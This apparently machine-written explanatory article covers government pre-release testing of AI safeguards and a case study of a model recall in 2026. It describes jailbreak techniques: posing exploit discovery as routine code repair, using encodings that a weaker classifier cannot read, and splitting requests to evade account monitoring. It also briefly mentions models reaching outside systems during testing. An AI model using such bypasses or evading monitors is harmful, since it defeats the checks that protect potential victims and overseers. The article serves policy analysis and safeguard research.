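# Submitting AI safeguards to government agencies for testing before deployment

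## AI safeguards and the agencies that test them

An AI safeguard is a technical or operational measure that a developer uses to stop people from using a model for harm. Examples include training the model to refuse certain requests and banning users who keep making them. Since 2024, several of the largest AI companies have agreed to let government experts in the United States and the United Kingdom examine their most capable models before public release. As part of this work, the experts attack the safeguards to find out whether they can be bypassed. The companies take part mostly voluntarily.

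Governments are interested in AI safeguards because of what the models can now do. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can discover security holes that nobody knew about, even in many systems with strong defences, and work out how to attack through them. It needs suitable tools and access, but no person has to direct each step. Both a hospital's security team and a gang trying to extort the hospital would want this ability, and their requests can look much the same. Safeguards are the developer's attempt to help the security team while refusing the gang.

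### The layers around a deployed model

No single safeguard reliably prevents misuse, so developers combine several. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic describes its safeguards for Claude Fable 5 as "defense in depth," a term from security engineering. It says that each mechanism is imperfect alone, but together they make the model very difficult to misuse.

Suppose someone with an ordinary account asks a model for a working chain of exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) against a water utility's control system. The safeguards that apply depend first on the kind of account. Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. Fable 5 goes to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, as Anthropic explained at the launch in June 2026, has the safeguards lifted in some areas and goes to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.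 OpenAI made a similar split for GPT-6 Astra and planned to open its most advanced cybersecurity uses to a group of testers first. The person asking about the water utility is in neither group, so the full set of safeguards applies.

The next obstacle is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. An input classifier should catch a plain request for an exploit chain, for example. After a block on Fable 5, the user sees a notice and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so the conversation can continue.

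The user might try again, claiming to work for the utility, and the classifier might let the new wording through to the main model. The model may well decline, because the developer has trained it to refuse requests of this kind, which is called refusal training. If the model starts to comply, an output classifier reads the answer and can stop it before it reaches the user. Refusal training changes the model itself, but classifiers are separate from it, so a developer can replace a classifier without retraining the large model. Anthropic did so within three weeks in June 2026, after a reported bypass had led to Fable 5's temporary withdrawal.

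A patient attacker might split the whole chain into forty small questions asked over several days, each innocent on its own. To catch this, account-level monitoring looks for patterns across many requests, and the developer can ban the accounts behind them. This monitoring requires stored conversations. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes a 30-day retention window for the two models. The window's stated purposes include catching novel attacks and abuse spread over several requests.

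If refusal training and a classifier each stopped nine in ten bad requests, together they would let through only one in a hundred, provided their failures were independent. But a good attacker looks for requests on which both fail. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes an attack in which the attacker and the model converse in a language or encoding that the main model understands and the weaker monitoring model does not. The classifier then adds little or no protection, however well it does on plain English.

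UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) divides safeguards into three types by function. "System safeguards", such as refusal training and classifiers, prevent people with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. "Access safeguards", such as vetting and bans, keep dangerous people from using it. "Maintenance safeguards" keep the other measures working as attacks improve; a programme that pays outsiders to report bypasses would be one. The principles do not cover protection against theft of the model itself.

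Nearly all of this depends on the developer running the model on computers it controls. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. A user can then cheaply remove the refusal training and switch off the classifiers, and the developer cannot patch copies that have already been downloaded.

### Jailbreaks and the safety margin

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks are much more serious than others, and much of the difference depends on how many behaviours they unlock. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, so the attacker in the example might get an exploit for one flaw and then need another jailbreak for the next step. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, so the attacker could use the same technique for every step of the attack and on the next target.

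By December 2025, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The forbidden information these jailbreaks extracted was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would have given. On June 30, 2026, Anthropic reported that no one had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though the public had only had access to the model for a few days. The company also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully immune. The realistic aim is to make jailbreaks take a lot of effort and to find the serious ones before criminals do.

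Developers can make attacks harder by setting the classifier to be stricter than necessary. A typical classifier scores each request by how dangerous it looks, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking begins. In a hypothetical day with 100,000 requests about computer security, 100 come from attackers. One cutoff might catch 90 of those 100 and also block 500 harmless requests, while a lower cutoff might catch 99 and block 5,000 harmless requests. The lower cutoff stops nine more attacks but adds 4,500 false positives, which are harmless requests that the safeguard blocks. Whether that trade is sensible depends on how much harm one missed attack could do.

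Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 aim to block plainly harmful requests, such as building an exploit chain, and ambiguous ones, such as searching a program for vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders do. They also block requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic calls this extra strictness a "safety margin". It made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, knowing that this would annoy people with legitimate work to do.

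Some jailbreaks only get a request in the margin past the classifier, and such a request was very unlikely to do harm. Anthropic calls these jailbreaks minor, and distinguishes them from narrow jailbreaks that reach something harmful and from universal ones. It is therefore hard to judge how serious a jailbreak is without knowing which request got through. Anthropic classified all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 as minor, but it was grading attacks on its own product, and it pointed out that the industry had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity at the time.

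### Capability evaluation and safeguard evaluation

Government testers run two easily confused kinds of test: capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do without its safeguards, and safeguard evaluations, which measure how well those safeguards hold.

A biology study is an example of the former. UK AISI compared non-experts who used frontier models to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus with a group who had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with the models (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Specialists call this gain "uplift", and NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has opened its draft guidance on measuring uplift for public comment until February 22, 2027. The result reflects the models' knowledge and how well they can explain it. It does not show how hard a malicious novice would have to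 work to get the same help from a product with its safeguards switched on.

Safeguards interfere with capability evaluations, because a model that refuses a task scores as if it could not do it. Developers therefore frequently give testers models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 release about the US government's testing centre, CAISI. Testers without such a version may need to break through the safeguards themselves, and UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) lists this among the institute's methods for bringing out a model's full ability. Jailbreaking is thus a preparatory step in a capability evaluation, whereas a safeguard evaluation measures how well the model resists it. An agency that announces it has "tested" a model could mean either kind of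 evaluation. NIST's release, for example, reports more than 40 completed evaluations without specifying how many examined safeguards.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show why a government needs to test safeguards as well as capabilities. They are the same underlying model, so they would get the same score on a test of hacking skill with the safeguards off. An official who had only that score would have to treat them alike. Withholding both would deny ordinary users a model whose dangerous abilities may be well guarded, while releasing both would give anyone access to what Anthropic described as the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model. The official needs evidence about how the safeguards perform to justify releasing one widely and limiting the other to a short list of vetted users.

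A safeguard result alone doesn't show how much risk a model poses. A jailbreak that takes ten minutes to find matters a great deal if the model can break into a utility's computer systems, but hardly at all if it cannot write a working exploit. UK AISI similarly warns that its own figures on models' willingness to answer harmful requests may not indicate the risk, since the answers may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

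Agencies probably can't infer how well a model resists attack from how capable it is, even though a more capable model might be expected to recognise attacks better. UK AISI compared models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attack in a public competition and found almost no relation (an R² of 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness). In tests of two leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed ten minutes to break the earlier one's safeguards against biological misuse with a publicly known universal jailbreak. The later one took over seven hours and a new technique. UK AISI attributes such differences mostly to how much effort a company puts into its defences. That effort can be uneven even within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a UK AISI researcher, describes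 a model that held out for about five hours against attacks on a narrow set of biological requests, and reports that the institute often finds other categories much easier to break.

In practice, capability testing tends to come first and to determine how strong the safeguards must be. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level none of its earlier models had reached, so it significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber activity.

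### The agencies

The British government founded UK AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025. Its stated mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier AI systems are. It tests for dangerous capabilities in areas such as chemistry, biology and hacking, tests safeguards, and works with developers to fix the weaknesses it finds. It does not license AI systems, and in October 2024 it judged that the science was too young for an evaluator to certify any system as safe.

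Its American counterpart has had three names. After President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. The institute signed its first agreements with companies on August 29, 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). In June 2025 (NIST, 2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In late September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*). By October 12, Reuters was using the centre's present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation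 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Its agreements and evaluations from mid-2025 to the summer of 2026 carry the name CAISI.

The centre's duties have changed little under its new name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists them in almost the same words as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in the federal government. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models. Neither list mentions safeguards against misuse by name, but CAISI tests them. It examined both the old and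 the new protections on Fable 5. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced separate agreements with CAISI and UK AISI, which provide for work on safeguards as well as tests of models.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, handles classified work on AI models' hacking ability. Its role dates from June 2, 2026, when Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary government review of the most capable models before release. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". This decision is based on capability, and the order does not provide for testing safeguards. In August the agency's deputy director,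 Tim Kosiba, said that it wanted access to all the models on the market and was discussing the scheme with developers, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*.

The European Union's AI Office, which the European Commission set up in 2024, supervises companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU. It checks that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It can demand documents from a company and evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can impose fines.

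## The Fable 5 case: a safeguard retested before redeployment

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass some of Claude Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw the model three days after its release. Anthropic trained a new classifier, CAISI tested it, and the model was available again by July 1. The case included most of the steps of a safeguard submission and took less than a month. Much of the public information about it comes from Anthropic or from unnamed officials, and their accounts often conflict.

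### Testing before the launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. In the month before, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated the same day as the release, concludes that breaking those safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total red-teaming the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic says the tests showed that the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any model already on the market.

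The British part of this work is better documented than the American part. The system card has a section on UK AISI's tests of the cyber safeguards, but no heading mentions CAISI. In its statement, Anthropic did not say which US agency was involved, how many of the hours were the government's, or what the government's testers concluded. Anthropic later wrote that CAISI had tested the original safeguards, but did not say whether this happened before the launch or after the recall. Some US testing of the safeguards therefore probably took place before June 9, but it is unclear how much.

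Fable 5 did not go through the formal review that Executive Order 14409 provides for, because that review did not exist yet. President Trump had signed the order a week earlier, and federal agencies had until August to set up the process. But Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several people who said the government had warned Anthropic to expect this release to be the order's first test case.

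### From Amazon's finding to the June 12 directive

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, were stress-testing Fable 5 in the week of its launch and promptly told Anthropic about the bypass they had found, according to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026). On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

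That version comes from two people familiar with Amazon. Politico heard instead that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later played down Jassy's part. He said at a House hearing in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and followed the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

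On Friday, June 12, officials tried to persuade Anthropic to take Fable 5 down voluntarily. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other senior officials, and argued that they had misunderstood the problem. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reprints a senior White House official's description of the export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details on the first call and only asked the company to pull the model within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Both speakers were anonymous and had an interest in defending their side, so it is hard to know how much a more conciliatory answer from Anthropic would have changed.

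Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. In it, he required a Commerce Department licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of the letter.

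The government did not publish the directive, so outsiders knew its contents only from Anthropic's description and press reports until Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The technical case for the directive is still known only second-hand. On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the evaluations and red-team reports he had relied on (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted.

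### Why an order about foreign nationals stopped everyone

Under US export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Lutnick applied this idea to the use of an AI model. A French engineer in Paris would need a licence, and so would a French student in Boston who lacked permanent residence and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

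The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers, including Americans, whom the order did not mention. It switched off Mythos 5 even though Amazon's finding concerned safeguards that model did not have. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that several allied governments lost access to Mythos, which they had been relying on to find weaknesses in critical systems.

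The Commerce Department's authority to do this is doubtful. Fable 5's users see its answers but not its parameters or source code, and the Harvard Law Review essay points out that the department's 2016 rule does not count potential access alone as a release of technology. The department could reply that a rival can train a copy of the model on a very large number of its answers, so access to the answers gives the technology away. But the department's deemed-export rule already excludes ordinary compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the directive on similar grounds.

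### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic gave a copy of Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a member of a Commerce Department technical advisory committee, who believed she was the only outside expert to have seen it. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers gave the models code containing security flaws, some publicly known and others they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but went ahead when the researchers presented the task as routine repair work. The researchers then turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps.

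A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Kahn (2026) observes in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could therefore use the same approach to find weaknesses in someone else's software. Anthropic also acknowledged on June 30 that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. In its June 12 statement, the company had mentioned only the discovery of a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

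Anthropic's main defence was a comparison with weaker models. It gave the same material to Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and each identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. If that is right, an attacker gained almost nothing by getting round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin.

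The company also objected to the standard the recall implied. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so a government that recalled models over such jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases.

Many security professionals agreed that the recall was a mistake. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter that about 100 people signed, including some from Nvidia, Google and Zoom. They wrote that models of this class were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that defenders needed them. According to Moussouris, her colleagues had not read Amazon's report when they signed. Their letter is good evidence of what practitioners could already do with other models, but weaker evidence about this bypass.

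Moussouris, who had read it, went further than Anthropic and denied that the behaviour was a bypass. In her view, finding a bug, fixing it and testing the fix is the most valuable thing a model can do for a defender.

Anthropic had said repeatedly that the hacking skills of its Mythos models were too dangerous for general release, and the case for selling Fable 5 to the public rested on its safeguards. Researchers got past some of those safeguards within days. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that officials reasoned that if Americans could do this, foreign adversaries could too. A comparison with weaker models does not fully answer this concern, because it covers only what Amazon's technique produced, and a variation might have produced something worse.

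The best evidence against that fear is the pre-launch red-teaming, which found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of attacks. Administration officials gave Fox Business a much more alarming account, saying that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. The article offers no evidence for this account, which contradicts both Anthropic and Moussouris. The reported bypass looks minor from the public information, but that judgement depends heavily on Anthropic, which ran the comparison and chose the outside reader.

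### The new classifier and CAISI's tests

The models came back in two stages. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 approved organisations, including major companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). He wrote in his letter that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these partners (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Since Mythos 5 runs without Fable 5's cyber safeguards, he probably meant the control over who could use it. He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*).

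Fable 5 stayed offline for a few more days. Meanwhile, the government permitted the version with fewer safeguards and blocked the one with more. This makes some sense if who has access matters more than the classifier, because a hundred vetted organisations are much easier to watch than the general public.

To redeploy Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier targeting the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may provide some information, but too little detail to help an attacker. It did not publish how many attempts the percentage is based on or how much their wording varied, and the figure does not cover other techniques.

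The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Her claim that it could not be fixed looks too strong, at least for the exact technique that Amazon used, but Anthropic itself concedes something close to her claim about defenders. After the models returned, Moussouris was still complaining about "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way.

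CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". This is the most favourable verdict on a safeguard attributed to the US government in this case, but the public has only Anthropic's account of it. In its post, the company does not explain how CAISI attacked the safeguards, how long it spent or how often it succeeded. It also does not separate the results for the old and new versions, so readers cannot tell how much CAISI thought the new classifier had added.

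Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. His post confirms that the government examined the model and was satisfied enough to let it return. It does not rate the safeguards, so it does not corroborate the description "extraordinarily strong". The word "approve" is also surprising, because CAISI's testing agreements are voluntary and do not make release depend on its approval.

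The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

### What the recall says about earlier testing

Taking part in government tests before the launch did not protect Anthropic from a recall. The tests produced evidence, but the arrangement did not require the government to act on it or to repeat the tests before overruling the company's decision to release.

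The Commerce Department's position is particularly awkward because CAISI is part of it. At the July hearing, members of Congress pressed Kessler on whether his export-control bureau had done its own analysis. He answered that this work belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI. Yet according to Anthropic, CAISI thought highly of both the original and the new safeguards. If CAISI already held that view on June 12, the department recalled a model whose safeguards its own experts rated highly. If not, it acted before they had finished. Either way, the favourable result did not prevent the recall, although it may have helped to end it.

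Kessler also told the committee that no interagency review had preceded the letter. His bureau normally consults the State, Defense and Energy departments about licence applications, but it does not have to do so before telling a single company that it needs a licence. About a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the directive, so a careful safeguard evaluation would have been hard to fit in.

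When a member of Congress asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Submission under the June order remains voluntary, but a company that declines has reason to expect that the bureau may use those tools.

### Anthropic's four commitments

On the day the controls ended, Anthropic made four promises about its future work with the US government:

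1. For models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will give designated government partners early access to the models and to the safeguards that go with them. The partners can test both before broad release, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside them.
2. When someone finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, Anthropic will investigate quickly and notify the government. It will share any new safeguards it builds in response, so that others can test them independently. It will also send the government its threat reports before publishing them and join the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June order created.
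3. Anthropic will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for government testing.
4. Anthropic will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The first two matter most for safeguards. The first gives evaluators what they need to test safeguards, and the second makes retesting a normal part of fixing a jailbreak. In June, retesting had been a condition for putting a product back on sale.

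Anthropic did not specify how long the early access would last or how much computing power Anthropic would provide. It also did not promise to hold back a model if the government's testers objected to its safeguards. Alongside the commitments, it announced a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks and began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It wanted the eventual rules to be binding regulation for all frontier developers. In its June 12 statement, it had already accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it used a fair and transparent process set out in law.

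### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI had a quieter dispute with the government in the same month. Gold reports in *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model* that the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its newest model. OpenAI released it to a restricted group on June 26, the same day that Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to its approved users.

Anthropic received a legal order after launching Fable 5, so customers who had started to build on it lost access overnight. OpenAI accepted a limit at release, and most of its customers only had to wait. OpenAI's approach is clearly less disruptive for a developer, and it gives evaluators time to work before the public depends on the model.

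Even so, OpenAI called the government reviews of its model unsustainable, according to Axios. The public knows less about this case than about Fable 5. Press accounts do not give the terms of the government's request or make clear whether its reviewers tested OpenAI's safeguards or only the model's capabilities.

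## Which rules invite or require a submission

Only China requires developers to complete a safety assessment and a government filing before they offer a model to the public. In the United States and the United Kingdom, developers submit models by agreement. The European Union and California require developers to document, publish and report, and New York will do so from January 2027, but none of the three requires official approval before release. Some of these rules barely address safeguards. For example, the US order that set up the government's pre-release review addresses what models can do but does not mention their safeguards.

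### The CAISI agreements

An agreement with CAISI is the most direct route for a US developer that wants the government to test its safeguards. In May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit new instructions from the Commerce Secretary.

The agreements cover joint research as well as access to models. When NIST announced the 2024 agreements, it described research into both the risks of models and ways to reduce them, which is broad enough to include safeguards. CAISI has done this kind of work, testing both the old and new protections on Fable 5.

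NIST announced the agreements in press releases that leave out most of the terms, including how early a company has to hand over a model and whether it can decline for a particular release. The results might not be published either. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing reports of its model assessments.

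### Executive Order 14409

The order of June 2, 2026 created a second route, mainly through the security agencies. President Trump had pulled an earlier draft hours before a signing ceremony in May over concerns that it would slow American companies in their race with China. Both versions were voluntary. The online journal Just Security found that the signed version cut the government's review window from 90 days to 30 and added a clause explicitly ruling out any mandate.

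The process starts with a test of hacking ability. The order directed the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set a threshold on it. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role, through NIST. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may learn how its model did without seeing the test.

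The next step is designation. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as a covered frontier model, and the NSA's director decides. The order does not require the developer to ask. Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, the definition would exclude a model that was unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon but mediocre at hacking.

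If the model qualifies, the White House text lets the developer give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Many summaries describe this as 30 days before release. The developer and the government together choose the partners, which get the model early partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A company that wanted its partners to start work on March 1 could give officials access from around January 30, and the public launch would come after the partner stage. The order does not limit how long that stage can last.

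The section does not authorise a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models, according to its final clause. This gives developers limited protection, because the clause restricts only what officials can do under that section, and another provision preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used such powers to restrict Fable 5. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under it if a review ran past 30 days. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the scheme voluntary "in name only".

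Officials could still study a model's safeguards during the 30 days, but the order does not require developers to submit evidence about them.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details in a voluntary framework. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and the next day staff went over it with AI companies at the White House. The administration decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models it covers.

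The public knows about the framework's contents mostly from people briefed at the August meetings. They told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. That sounds broader than the order's cyber test, and might include biological or chemical risks. But a source told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that the companies had no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". A developer slightly behind the leaders would have to ask whether its model was covered.

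The framework leaves out open models. According to Axios, it explicitly says that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after their release. The review therefore does not cover the models whose protections are easiest to remove. Some companies that publish their weights are unhappy about this, and told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that look government-approved.

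Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. This helps with testing safeguards, because an early version may lack the final refusal training or classifiers. But the published accounts contain no mention of reviewers testing safeguards.

During the review, the model is supposed to be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Employees' access would be limited. Axios did not specify whose employees, but Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the limit could hinder safeguard testing, since engineers need to reproduce a weakness before they can fix it.

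It is also unclear when the 30 days begin and what happens when they end. De Mooy points to GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model that was released to a restricted group in June and stayed limited to that group for about two weeks. That release came before the framework was finished, but it left undefined when the clock starts, what justifies an extension and what happens if a deadline is missed. De Mooy proposes that developers be free to release a model when the period expires unless the government invokes a specific legal power.

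#### What the records reveal

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four federal agencies on September 1. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) argues that the June order classifies only the benchmarking method, and that the government had already shown the framework to private companies. A White House spokesperson seemed to partly concede this, saying that the administration would not share material with everyone merely because it was unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*.

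The first release, in mid-September, was 132 pages long, with nearly all of the pages redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in it beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions: Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer.

On October 30 the government refused to release anything more from its searches at four offices. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that it did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Its lawyers now argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", which is hard to square with the spokesperson's remark. They did have to supply an index of what they were withholding, and this is more informative than the redacted pages.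 Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises it:

- The framework is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated July 31.
- The record that the government cites for its legal authority is a draft of the executive order from May 24.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, almost all of them emails, naming the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. They date from June 25 to September 17.

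The document has to cover designation, confidentiality, security and partner selection in seven pages, so it probably contains little about test methods, although those could be in a separate classified document.

According to the index, the partner lists come from confidential customer lists that companies gave the government. A submission under the order may therefore include the names of the customers a company wants to serve first, and officials clear them. The 28 messages begin five weeks before the framework's date, and one day before OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. So officials were apparently clearing customers before they had finished the rules for doing so.

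### The September accord and its deadlines

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits the companies to checks on their own work and neither invites nor requires them to submit anything to a government tester.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. These controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, as well as models that break into systems on their own. An internal team then checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company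 fixes any problems.

The accord isn't legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it has no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. The accord also doesn't specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. An auditor could examine a company's jailbreak defences as part of its controls, or spend the whole audit on whether the company notices when its own agents misbehave. The accord's wording fits the second kind of audit better, perhaps because three of the signatories had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing.

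The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some at a December 3 meeting with members of the administration's AI task force, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place.

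The commitment on the board committee is softer, as the companies "will aim to" have it meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement carried by the broadcaster CNA. The December deadline for the auditor applies only to hiring. As Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every deadline without anyone outside it having tested a safeguard.

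All of this rests on agreements and an executive order. No federal statute requires a developer to submit a frontier model for testing before release. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear what the new majority will do about AI, and think the states may move faster.

### The United Kingdom

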